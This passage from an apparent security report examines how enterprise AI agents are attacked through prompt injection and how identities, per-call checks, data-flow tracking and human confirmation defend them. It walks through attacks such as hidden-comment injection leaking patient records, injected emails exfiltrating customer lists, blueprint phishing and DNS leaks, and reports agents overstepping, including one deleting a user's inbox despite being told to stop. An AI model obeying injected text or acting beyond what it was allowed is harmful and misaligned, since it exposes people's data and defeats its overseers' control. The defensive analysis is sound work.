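Microsoft announced agent accounts for Copilot Studio on October 15, 2026. Moore (2026), in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*, presents them as part of a move toward agents that belong to the organization and "persist beyond any one individual's role or tenure". Entra builds such an account in stages:

1. A developer or administrator creates a *blueprint*, a template that sets the permissions and other settings for one kind of agent.
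2. The company uses the blueprint to create an *agent identity*, which is the agent's main account. Microsoft gives it no password. The agent signs in with the blueprint's credentials and has its own permissions, an arrangement that Microsoft recommends for scheduled tasks and background work.
3. If the agent needs a mailbox, or a service that accepts only user accounts, the company can add an *agent's user account*. Each agent identity can have at most one.

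The user account has no password either and can sign in only through its agent identity. According to Microsoft, it cannot hold privileged administrator roles, and its permissions are roughly those of a guest, with more ability to list the company's users and groups. It can gain more access by joining a group.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether agent user accounts can be members of dynamic groups, whose members Entra selects by rule. Microsoft says in its description of these accounts that they can, but says in a separate FAQ that the rules can't target them. If they can be members, a rule such as "everyone in the sales department" could give an agent access that nobody specifically approved. An administrator would be wise to check which groups an agent belongs to.

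According to Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?*, published on November 11, 2026, supported agents can now have a Microsoft 365 account, a directory profile, a place in the organization chart and limited permissions in Teams and Outlook. Microsoft divides responsibility for these agents among several administrators. An identity administrator controls what the account can access. A Power Platform administrator controls which connectors and operations are available in the environment, and can block everything the company hasn't approved.

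This division gives some protection against permissions that grow over time. Suppose someone asks Dana to add renewal reminders, and an administrator gives the agent's account access to contract dates. If the company later drops the reminders, the account may keep that access. A connector policy could still prevent the agent from using that access if the policy blocks the operation that fetches the dates.

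An account that belongs to the company also needs a person to look after it. Since May 2026, companies have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing them. Microsoft (2026) lists "who owns each agent" among the questions this raises. Microsoft's documentation distinguishes the owners, sponsors and managers of agent identities. Naming a sponsor helps only if the company names a new one when that person leaves.

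Giving agents their own accounts improves the logs only to a limited extent. Entra's audit log records actions by an agent identity as those of a service principal, the general name for an application's account, and actions by an agent's user account as those of a user. An investigator has to look up the account's ID to find out that it belongs to an agent. The log also doesn't show whose email triggered the agent. The company can solve this by storing the ID of the triggering message with the record of each run.

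Someone also has to receive the warnings, since no user is watching the agent. Heil (2026) notes in *Agent Governance Is a Team Sport* that alerts about Copilot Studio agents may not appear in Microsoft's security portal unless the company has set up the necessary connector.

If an administrator deletes an agent identity, its user account can no longer sign in, but it stays in the directory until someone deletes it by hand.

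An Entra identity may not work for Dana's customer database. Agent identities can't use Entra's sign-in pages, so they can't reach outside services through the usual forms of single sign-on, in which one login gives access to several services. Unless the database accepts the Entra identity some other way, the agent will still need a service account there.

Blueprints also give attackers a new target. Anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can use every agent identity made from it, as Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) warns. Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) demonstrates an attack in which one approval of an attacker's blueprint could let the attacker create up to 250 agent identities in the victim's directory. Antipov's *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами* (2026) reports no evidence of real attacks. Microsoft plans to let ordinary users create blueprints by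 default, according to Redmond's *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints* (2026). Administrators will be able to turn this off.

### What Mallory can still obtain

Suppose an administrator gives the ticket agent a limited account. The agent needs only the customers with an open ticket, currently 900 of the 40,000. For each one, the account can read three fields: the company's name, the contact's email address and the ticket's status. If a full record has 20 fields, Dana's login could read 800,000 values (40,000 × 20). The new account can read 2,700 (900 × 3), about a third of one percent as many.

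Mallory emails the inbox and tells the agent to send back a list of every customer whose contract ends this quarter. Even if the model follows the instruction, the attack can no longer use Dana's access. The agent's account can't read contract dates, phone numbers or notes from the database, or any data about the other 39,100 customers.

But Mallory can ask for the 2,700 pieces of data that the account does reach. They list 900 customers who are waiting for help, with an address for each. Mallory could pose as the support team and write to all of them, mentioning the real status of their tickets and asking them to "confirm" a password.

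The limit of 900 also applies only at any one time. If the average ticket stays open for ten days, almost 33,000 tickets pass through the system in a year. Many will come from the same customers, but an attacker who returned every week could still collect far more than 900 names. Mallory might even be able to choose some of those names. If any email can open a ticket, a message written in the name of Northgate Dairy would give the account access to Northgate's record.

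The agent is therefore still a confused deputy for everything its account can do, because it can use that access on Mallory's behalf. Gallo's definition covers this case, although Siu and colleagues' condition is hard to apply without a signed-in user. Limiting the account would rule out this misuse only if the administrator removed its access to everything Mallory isn't allowed to read, and then the agent couldn't answer customers.

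Hartman makes a similar point about cloud systems in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, and attributes the problem to how agents work rather than to misconfiguration. He also warns that several narrow credentials can add up to broad access. If the ticket agent's email login can open every message in the shared inbox, Mallory could ask for other customers' correspondence, which may contain the contract details that the database account can't read.

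### Narrowing the account and its tools

Turning off unneeded operations addresses the inbox problem. The guide to autonomous agents gives the example of a holiday-planning agent that starts when an email arrives. Its maker enables only the operations for replying to and sending email, so an injection can't make the agent list or open messages in the mailbox. But an injection can still use the send operation to email any other information the agent has to any address, so the ticket agent should have only the reply operation.

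Read-only access to the database would prevent Mallory from closing other customers' tickets or changing their contact addresses. It wouldn't protect the 2,700 pieces of data, because stealing them requires only reading. If the agent has to close tickets, the administrator can let it change only the status field, provided the database supports permissions for single fields.

An allowlist of senders can keep many of Mallory's messages from reaching the model. Zenity recommended one after its attack on the replica of McKinsey's agent. Dana's company could accept messages only from addresses already in its customer records. Mallory would then have to forge a customer's address, break into a customer's mailbox or persuade a customer to forward a message. The company's mail system can catch many forgeries, but it can't detect when a genuine customer has pasted in someone else's text. The allowlist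 would also leave new customers without an answer.

The list has to cover everything the agent reads. If the agent starts at 6 a.m. each day and works through the night's emails, no sender has started it, so a rule about who may start the agent would not block any of the emails. The platform would have to filter the inbox before the agent opens any messages.

Short-lived tokens help most against someone who steals a token. Hartman cites the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, software that held companies' keys for many AI services. Criminals compromised it and collected credentials affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. Hartman proposes a broker as a remedy, a separate program that issues tokens to agents one task at a time. One part of the broker approves or rejects requests but holds no credentials, and another part issues the tokens but can't approve requests.

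In Hartman's example, an agent monitors a cloud system and needs access to performance data, a database, a ticketing system and Slack. The broker gives it a token that only lets it read the performance data and expires after 60 seconds. Hartman argues that an attacker who takes over the agent at this point can't reach the other three services, because the agent doesn't yet have tokens for them.

That is true of an attacker who has only the stolen token. Mallory doesn't need that token, though, if an injected instruction can make the agent request another one. The agent describes its own task when it requests access, and the broker already allows it to use all four services for its normal work. Hartman has the broker compare each request with the agent's past behavior, so it may detect an unusual one, but a request by the ticket agent to read open tickets would look normal.

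Fixing the recipients protects better against Mallory, because it determines who receives the data. If an agent can email only five sales managers, an injected instruction to email the customer list to anyone else fails, even if the model tries to follow it. An agent that writes a nightly report for those managers doesn't need to email anyone else. But the restriction blocks only email, and an attacker may find another route, as Zenity did when it leaked Salesforce data through DNS.

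The ticket agent can't have fixed recipients as long as it replies directly to customers. Dana could instead have it send drafts to the support team, for someone to approve in the morning. Mallory's list would arrive in an employee's inbox, where a reply containing 900 email addresses should be easy to spot. But customers would have to wait until morning for an answer, and Dana built the agent to avoid that delay.

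## Checking each tool call outside the model

The ticket agent's limited account determines what the agent can do for anyone who writes to it, but not whether a particular customer should see a particular ticket. *Per-call authorization* can determine this by having a program outside the model check, before a tool call runs, whether the requester may make that call with those arguments.

Giving an agent a tool does not by itself limit which records the agent can request. Once Dana has added "get record", the model can fill in any of 40,000 record numbers, and the calls for records 4711 and 9120 differ only in that number. Tenable's travel agent had a tool that returned one reservation at a time, but nothing checked whose reservation it was.

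### The assistant that accepted any patient number

The security company Quarkslab built a small medical assistant, FailMed AI, to demonstrate the problem. John Doe, patient number 1, signs in and asks a chatbot about his records. The chatbot's tool for retrieving medical histories takes a patient number as its argument. The tool's code passes this number to the database without checking that it belongs to the person who signed in.

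At first the chatbot's instructions only described its job. John asked for another patient's history by number and received it. Quarkslab then added a sentence saying that the model could access only the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. But the stricter instructions did not stop an indirect injection. John gave the chatbot a web page that appeared to describe a diabetes study, and the model followed instructions in a hidden comment on the page to retrieve and print everything about patient 2.

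The repaired tool takes John's number from his login session and refuses the call if the model supplies a different one. When Quarkslab restored the original, weaker instructions and repeated the hidden-comment attack, the tool refused. A shorter version of the fix removes the number argument, so the tool always returns the signed-in patient's history.

The test used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. A current model might well ignore the hidden comment, so the test is weak evidence of how often such an attack would succeed today. The repair doesn't depend on the model, because even if a model follows every injection and calls the tool for patient 2, the tool will detect that the ID doesn't match patient 1.

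### The same repair for Dana's agent

Sam needs 150 records, so Dana's tool has to keep its argument. It can still check the number:

```
function get_record(record_id):
    user = user_signed_in_to_chat()
    allowed = records_assigned_to(user)
    if record_id is not in allowed:
        return "Access denied"
    return read_from_database(record_id, login = "Dana")
```

The model supplies only the record number. The platform identifies the user, and the company's list of customer assignments determines which records are allowed. The database still receives Dana's login, but Sam can't get the agent to use it for record 9120, whether he asks innocently or claims to be covering the whole region. This puts the rule about assigned customers back into program code, where Jane had it. Unlike end-user credentials, it also works for employees who have no database account.

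Dana's broad login is still a weakness. If a colleague finds the stored connection and uses it directly, as Jane's colleagues did, the function never runs. A mistake in the function could also expose all 40,000 records. With Sam's own login, the database would still limit access to 150. End-user credentials are therefore safer where everyone has an account. Dana would also need a developer's help, because she doesn't write code.

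The overnight ticket agent has no signed-in user, but the mail system records the address each email came from. The company could replace the ticket lookup with a tool that takes the sender's address from the mail system and returns only that customer's tickets. It could also limit the reply tool to the same address. Mallory's request for a list of 900 customers would then fail, because the model could not choose whose tickets to look up or where to send the reply. Forging a customer's address would gain Mallory little, since the reply would go to the real customer.

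### What the toolkits leave to the developer

Developers usually have to add such a check themselves, as Mellafe Zuvic's audit of three toolkits showed. The toolkits do provide control over which tools a model can use. The audit calls this "capability gating", using "capability" in a different sense from Hardy.

LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool the model named, usually check the format of the arguments, and run the tool. A developer can attach code that observes each call, but nothing guarantees that this code can stop one. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists. If not, it sends the model a "not found" message but doesn't send the company a security alert.

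The stakes are highest for the Stripe toolkit because it handles payments. Developers can limit which actions the agent can take and what its key permits. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on the amount, the customer and the buyer's redirect URL exactly as the model wrote them.

Mellafe Zuvic read specific versions of the public source code and tested no live service, so Stripe's own servers may run checks that don't appear in that code. Mellafe Zuvic also doesn't classify the audit's findings as software vulnerabilities, because the toolkits work as designed and leave this decision to whoever builds the agent.

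When building the three conference agents, Gomez thought that restricting an agent's tools also controlled access to the data. The server the agents shared checked nothing. The connector's exported definition listed no security scheme, so Copilot Studio had no credential to send. Gomez had also connected the server to the internet through a tunnel that allowed anonymous access. While the tunnel was open, anyone with the web address could use all eight of the server's tools, including those that Copilot Studio withheld from a particular agent.

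Gomez now calls such a tool list a "catalog" and keeps the word "permission" for rules that still hold when the caller is not the agent. Microsoft's SQL MCP Server is one way to get such rules, because it applies permissions to individual tables and fields whichever tool makes the request. But it also comes with general-purpose tools, and an agent given the one for reading records can read every table the server exposes unless an administrator sets finer permissions. Rules for tables and fields alone also wouldn't separate record 4711 from record 9120, which would normally be rows of the same table. Gomez describes moving the demonstration to this server as a rewrite and had not yet done it.

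### ScopeGate

A missing check matters only if models propose improper calls. In Mellafe Zuvic's test of 27 models, the cheaper ones attempted the unauthorized call 60 percent of the time on average and the flagships 19 percent, but individual models varied widely. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted it every time, while the one flagship that never did was a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test measured attempts in a sandbox, not successful thefts, and the averages have no confidence intervals.

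The attacker's wording mattered as well. In a separate comparison, a crude injection worked 2.7 percent of the time on the model Mistral Large. When the attacker presented the same action as a necessary part of the user's task, the rate rose to 45.9 percent. A company that tests its agent only with crude attacks would badly underestimate the risk.

Mellafe Zuvic also wrote a check called ScopeGate, which sits between the model and the tools. It examines each call in five stages:

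1. **Scope.** It refuses any tool that the company's policy doesn't list.
2. **Authorization.** It compares sensitive arguments, such as an account number, with a list of approved values.
3. **Money ceiling.** For payments and refunds, the amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a set limit.
4. **Idempotency.** Some actions must not happen twice by accident. For these, the surrounding program has to supply a key that identifies the request.
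5. **Default deny.** It allows a call only if every earlier stage has passed, and treats an error as a refusal.

No language model takes part in ScopeGate's decision. LangChain had allowed the simulated merchant's agent to send payouts to the attacker's account. When the agent proposed the same payouts under ScopeGate, it refused them at the authorization stage because the account wasn't on the list of allowed accounts.

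Mellafe Zuvic tried to get past ScopeGate with 48 prepared calls that used tricks such as invisible characters, lookalike letters and misspelled tool names. ScopeGate allowed none of them. An earlier prototype had failed on an amount set to "not a number", a value that computers use for impossible results. In another test, a different model attacked ScopeGate for 40 rounds and was told the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate allowed none. The other 11 rounds produced nine malformed calls and two legitimate ones, and ScopeGate allowed the two legitimate ones.

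The zeros apply only to the attacks and number of rounds tested, and don't prove that no bypass exists. The comparison of wordings used one author's collection of single-turn scenarios, and the payments were simulated. ScopeGate only limits what a compromised model can do through the tools it covers. It doesn't prevent injection or control what the model writes to the user.

The evidence that ScopeGate allows legitimate calls is weaker than the evidence that it stops attacks. The main test for wrongful refusals had ten legitimate calls, and ScopeGate allowed all ten. A check that refused 10% of legitimate calls would still pass such a test about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

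Dana's company would also have to adapt the published algorithm, which ties approved values to a tool rather than to a user. The company would have to load Sam's 150 record numbers when Sam signs in, and a different list for each colleague.

### Who may write the policy

Mellafe Zuvic insists that ScopeGate's policy come from a source that the model can't influence. An injected email may cause the model to propose a payment to the attacker's account, but it can't add that account to the approved list. If the model also wrote the list, the same email could cause it to add the account, and the check would approve the payment.

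Indirect influence is just as dangerous. Suppose Dana's agent has a second tool, which changes the representative assigned to a customer, and `records_assigned_to` reads those assignments. Sam could get the agent to assign Northgate Dairy to him and then ask for record 9120. The check on the second call would work as written and allow him to read the record. Mellafe Zuvic's rule excludes this by requiring that nothing in the policy come from a model's output at any stage and that the policy not change during a conversation. The design in *aiAuthZ* (2026) keeps the policy and the stored secrets on a separate machine, and the agent has no credentials to read or change either.

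*ToolFence* (2026) is less strict. A model drafts the rules for each task from only the user's request and the tool descriptions. Ordinary code then overwrites parts of the draft so that the model can't give itself more authority. Mallory can't influence the rules, because the drafting model never reads her email. The method does little to restrain Sam, because the model turns his request into rules. If he asks for record 9120, the draft may well allow it. The company still has to supply the rule about whose records Sam may read.

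### Tracking where data came from

The check in `get_record` only covers who is making the request. If Sam is using the agent when it opens Mallory's email, an injected call for one of Sam's 150 records passes the check. To stop Mallory, the company also needs to check where the data goes next, and sometimes which text led to the call.

DelegateGuard, a design by Tran-Truong and colleagues, covers agents that hand parts of a task to other agents. Each agent receives a grant that lists its purpose, the kinds of data it may handle, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send to and how far it may pass the work on. An agent can give other agents grants no wider than its own. Cancelling a grant also ends every grant derived from it. An agent that formats a customer summary for Sam might be allowed to return text to him but not to email anyone.

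In single-step tests, two small models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 attacks, and DelegateGuard blocked every one. Tran-Truong and colleagues acknowledge that those attacks called for something the grant plainly excluded, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. In longer conversations, DelegateGuard reduced leaks from 38 of 45 attacked workflows to 9, and the agents completed all 45 legitimate tasks.

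In a comparison of whole workflows, DelegateGuard and a plain list of allowed destinations both leaked in 20 percent of attacks. DelegateGuard did better in ten other cases, where it permitted none of the attempted actions and the plain list permitted all of them. In five of these cases, an agent tried to continue after someone had canceled the task, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong kind of data to an allowed destination.

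CaMeL, a design from 2025, tracks individual pieces of data. Suppose Sam asks the agent to answer the newest email in the shared inbox, a question about when a contract ends. Following the descriptions by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and in *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL would proceed like this:

1. A planning model sees Sam's request and the tool descriptions, but not the email. It writes a short program that opens the email, finds the customer's name, looks up the contract date and replies.
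2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. A separate model with no tools reads the email and returns the customer's name.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, it compares the tags with the company's policy.

If Mallory wrote the email, an instruction to export the customer list has no effect, because the program has no step for that. Mallory could still name Northgate Dairy and so choose which contract the agent looks up. But if the policy allows only Northgate and its representative to receive the date, the interpreter checks the tags and refuses to send it to Mallory.

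The tag-based design in *AGENTCAP* (2026) rejects a sensitive argument only if its value comes solely from untrusted text. An address that Sam typed himself is therefore acceptable even if it also appears in Mallory's message.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defenses against an attacker that rewrites its injections over six rounds, guided by which ones succeed. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but it prevented the agents from finishing many ordinary tasks:

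| Model | Tasks completed, no defense | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no defense | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

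The same attacker raised its success rate against PIGuard, a filter that looks for injections, from 0 to 28 percent on GPT-4o mini. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on detecting injections, so rewording one helps an attacker little. Whether that protection is worth using depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL lowered an attack rate that was already 1.8 percent, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed by almost 30 percentage points.

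Some designs reduce task completion less. Progent, which limits an agent to the tool calls that a user's request seems to need, lowered the completion rate by 4 to 11 percentage points in this test and let through 0.5 to 7.7 percent of attacks. But rules that suit predictable work can make an agent nearly useless when the work varies. On a second set of more open-ended tasks, Progent cut GPT-4o mini's completion rate from 46.7 to 6.7 percent.

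Stronger models may reduce this drawback, because they write better plans. Peters-Gill and colleagues found this with a version of CaMeL for several cooperating agents, which they developed after showing that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. In their test, three agents each ran CaMeL, and a database of job applicants contained an injection. Two agents treated the database text as data, but one of them copied it into a request to the third. The third agent took the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Their version sends instructions and data through separate channels. On a wider set of tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with ordinary CaMeL and 0.0 percent with the new version.

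### Permitted calls and faulty policies

Before he leaves for a competitor, Sam can ask for each of his 150 records in turn. Every call is permitted, and only the total is suspicious. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of many permitted calls as one of the field's two main unsolved problems. Some designs count calls. *Agenra* (2026) describes quotas that include failed calls. But *aiAuthZ* keeps one count per tool for a whole workspace. If all 600 staff shared a workspace and each looked up five customers a day, the daily limit would have to be at least 3,000, and Sam's 150 would pass unnoticed unless he had his own limit.

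An agent can also leak a secret through a permitted destination. All nine of DelegateGuard's remaining leaks in the longer conversations came from a code-review task in which the agent was allowed to post comments that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that any check that ignores a message's content and length has this gap, because it must treat a harmless comment and one containing a secret identically. They also tried a monitor that searched outgoing messages for the secret. It stopped every leak but blocked four of five legitimate tasks, which needed to send the same information to someone entitled to it.

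Some requests let an attacker's text determine what the agent does. If Sam tells the agent to follow the instructions in his newest email, and Mallory sent that email, he has authorized Mallory's instructions himself. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that four independent data-tracking systems struggle with this kind of task, and suggests that this difficulty is a limit of the whole approach.

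A check can also fail because it relies on forged information. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote emails whose text imitated the format of a second email from a trusted sender. The model then carried out the user's real task with the attacker's data. The attack succeeded up to 50 percent of the time against defenses that had stopped almost all injected instructions. The ticket agent's tool would avoid this particular attack because it takes the sender's address from the mail system, not from the model's reading of the message.

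Finally, these checks depend on someone writing the policy correctly. *Agenra* lists what its check trusts the application to decide, including which sources are reliable and when to issue an approval. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added a single outside address to DelegateGuard's grants for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, although the check itself hadn't changed. Making the grants too narrow, by leaving out the permission to send data, blocked all 45 legitimate tasks.

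Dana's company would face both kinds of mistake whenever responsibilities change. On the day Sam covers for his sick colleague, the check would block his question about Northgate Dairy until someone added record 9120 to his list. If nobody removed it when the colleague returned, Sam would keep access to that record.

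## Asking the user to confirm before the agent acts

Asking for confirmation leaves the decision to a person at the moment the agent is about to act. This helps in situations that the writer of a policy couldn't foresee, such as Sam covering for a sick colleague. Suppose Sam asks for a summary of the shared inbox, and Mallory's email leads the agent to try to send a customer list to an outside address. The platform pauses the agent and asks Sam to confirm, and Sam knows he never wanted to send anything.

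### How a sound confirmation works

1. The model proposes a tool call, such as "send email", with a recipient, a text and an attachment.
2. The platform holds the call, and the model can't release it.
3. The platform shows a person the action, the recipient and the data. It takes these from the call itself, not from the model's description of the call.
4. The person approves or refuses. If nobody answers, the platform treats the silence as a refusal.
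5. The platform runs the call once, exactly as the person saw it. If the recipient or the attachment changes, it asks again.

The platform has to hold each action until the user confirms it, because a model may ignore an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

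Showing the user the right data is difficult. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the agent put the raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

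Hossain and colleagues therefore want the request to repeat the user's original restriction word for word and to state the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one. The reviewer should also be able to open the records behind that statement. Sam would learn little if he were asked only to approve sending "contracts.csv". It would help him more to see that the file holds 1,300 records from the customer database and that the recipient's address isn't in the company's records.

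Each approval must also cover only one call. Hossain and colleagues cite research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the agent carries out. An "Always allow" button openly permits actions the user hasn't reviewed. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Options, Not Clicks* that a user who clicks it for an email tool has approved every later email, regardless of recipient or attachments. If Sam clicked it while answering Harbour Foods, the agent could send Mallory's list a week later without asking.

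Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a program that offers narrower choices, such as always allowing files from one folder to go to one recipient. On 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, it let through 98.3 percent of the harmless calls without asking the user and caught 99.4 percent of the calls that went beyond what the user had allowed. In a study with 16 people, 15 preferred it to the usual buttons. People are more likely to use the narrow option if they like it, but their preference doesn't show that they made safer decisions.

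### Settings on current platforms

In Copilot Studio, a maker who adds a workflow to an agent as a tool can turn on "Ask the end user before running". According to Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents*, the option is off by default, but Microsoft recommends it for sensitive or regulated work and for changes made on the user's behalf. The maker can write the message the user sees. If the message is only "Shall I send the email?", the user may approve without seeing the recipient's address.

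In a roadmap entry dated September 1, 2026, Microsoft said it was developing a stricter control and planned to release it that month. Makers would be able to require approval for individual tools, regardless of the agent's instructions. The request would appear in the chat and describe what the agent intends to do. The user could approve, deny or "approve for the session". Approving for the session has the same weakness as "Always allow", but for a shorter time. If it covers the whole tool, Sam's approval of one reply would also cover an email that Mallory triggers ten minutes later.

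OpenAI lets the builders of custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose, mark an operation as "consequential". ChatGPT then asks the user to confirm before every use and offers no "always allow" button. If the builder leaves the mark out, ChatGPT treats GET requests, which normally only retrieve data, as not consequential and all other requests as consequential, according to OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions*. Microsoft uses the same mark for some plugins in Microsoft 365 Copilot and advises developers to apply it to any action that has side effects in another system.

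After PipeLeak, Salesforce made human confirmation the default for an agent's email actions, according to Claw Times. That step would have given the employee in Capsule's test a chance to refuse. However, it covers only email, and in SalesBleed the data left through DNS.

Agents built from code may act without user confirmation unless the developer adds that step. Mellafe Zuvic found that neither LangChain nor LlamaIndex requires human approval by default.

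### Who should approve

Asking Sam to confirm works well when he is honest and the attack comes from Mallory. Sam knows what he asked for, he loses nothing by refusing, and the email would harm his employer. This is true whichever login the agent uses.

Asking for confirmation fails when Sam, the user, is the attacker. If he asks the agent to email him every contract that ends this quarter and the platform asks whether he is sure, he will say yes. His approval shows only that he wants the records. Under an embedded identity, he would be approving the use of Dana's access, which he has no authority to do. Similarly, the customer in Tenable's test who got a $1,000 trip for $0 would have confirmed the new price.

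Sam can make the same mistake even if he is honest. He doesn't know that he isn't allowed to see Northgate Dairy's record, so he would approve the lookup.

An agent with an embedded identity therefore has to send the confirmation request to Dana or to whoever is responsible for the data. Dana can judge whether a colleague should use her account, but the company decides who may read customer records, so the head of sales might be the better choice for a large export. If the agent uses end-user credentials, Sam's own confirmation is enough to protect his access from Mallory.

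Not all platforms make this distinction. Copilot Studio's "Ask the end user before running" setting sends the confirmation request to the person chatting. Creatio, which sells customer-management software, lets a company choose between "self-confirmation" by the chatting user and "delegated approval", which is the default.

Dana couldn't approve every lookup, though. If each of the 600 staff made five a day, she would receive more than six requests a minute over an eight-hour day. She would need an automatic check for the ordinary lookups, so that only exceptions reached her.

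The overnight ticket agent has no user to ask, so someone has to receive its requests later. Microsoft released a preview of a way to do this in Copilot Studio in November 2025. *Request information from human review* (Microsoft, 2025) explains that the automated flow pauses and sends a form through Outlook to reviewers the maker has named. The reviewers must belong to the company's own Microsoft directory, so the agent can't send the form to Mallory.

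The flow uses the first response it receives and ignores the rest, so if Dana names five reviewers, the quickest one decides, and that person may also be the least careful. Microsoft's *Human in the loop* lists a separate multistage approval, also in preview, which would suit a request that needs more than one person's consent.

Second, the flow resumes once a reviewer submits the form, even if the answer is "no", so Dana has to add a condition that sends the email only after a "yes". She also has to remove any other email tool from the agent, or the model could send the message without starting the flow.

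### Confirming a lookup

Platforms usually ask the user to confirm changes but not reads. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, a user approves the first connection to a plugin, and after that Microsoft requires no confirmation for operations that retrieve data. For other operations, Copilot shows the user the data to be sent and asks for confirmation. Glean's *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write actions* describes the same division for a workplace agent platform. Glean's web app pauses before an agent creates or updates a record, but not before searches and lookups. Glean left the behavior in Slack and Teams unchanged, so the same agent may ask for confirmation in the web app but not in Slack or Teams.

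Asking users to confirm only when the agent sends data, and not when it reads data, spares them thousands of questions and can still work against an outside attacker. If Mallory gets the agent to read customer records, she has nothing until the agent sends them, so the user can still stop her by refusing to confirm.

Confirmation comes too late to stop Sam from getting data through the chat, because his answer appears as soon as the agent has read the record. Tenable's researcher obtained other customers' card details through lookups alone, so a platform that requests confirmation only for changes would not have requested it. A request to confirm an email can also expose data to Sam, even if he refuses to send it. If Mallory's injection uses Dana's login to collect 1,300 records and the platform shows Sam the attachment, he may see customer records he isn't allowed to read. The request should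 describe such data without displaying it, or go to someone who is allowed to see it.

A request to read data can also send data out. In SearchLeak, the image address carried the data, and the browser sent it through an ordinary GET request when fetching the picture. A rule that exempts every GET request from confirmation would exempt this one too. A company should therefore require approval based on where the data goes, and treat a lookup at an unfamiliar web address like an outgoing message.

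### What people approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve nearly every action it asks them to confirm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the rate as 93 percent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97 percent. Most of the requests were probably safe, so these rates alone don't prove that users are careless.

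A research vendor working for Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task and, in each session, replaced one ordinary approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests.

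Anthropic used the study to argue for its own product, an automatic check that blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Sam might check an email more carefully if it contained his own customers' details. But the drop within sessions fits the consent fatigue that South describes, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

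Hossain and colleagues studied how much the content of an approval request matters by giving each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of request. Each volunteer judged 12 proposed actions, of which half were legitimate and half broke the user's restrictions, including cases like the invoice file.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
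|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers who saw more information clearly approved fewer unsafe actions, but they also decided more slowly and refused slightly more legitimate work. It is less certain that stating the combined effect works better than showing the log. After adjustment, its advantage was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better than the log to 3.8 points worse. When the breach depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 such actions with either display.

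Even with the best confirmation request, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. If Sam approved each of Mallory's attempts independently with that probability, she would have about a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts (1 − 0.758⁴). In practice, Sam would probably become suspicious after the second strange request. But he might see only one bad action a year and no longer expect it, whereas the volunteers saw one every other time.

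People may also approve an action because it seems useful. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The agent overstepped without any injection. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject each action approved those seven 40.3 percent of the time. Most of this group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which is understandable, but 35.3 percent also let it read private messages, which the task did not call for.

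Outside the laboratory, some users avoid confirmation requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the agent acted on automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, the request showed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files.

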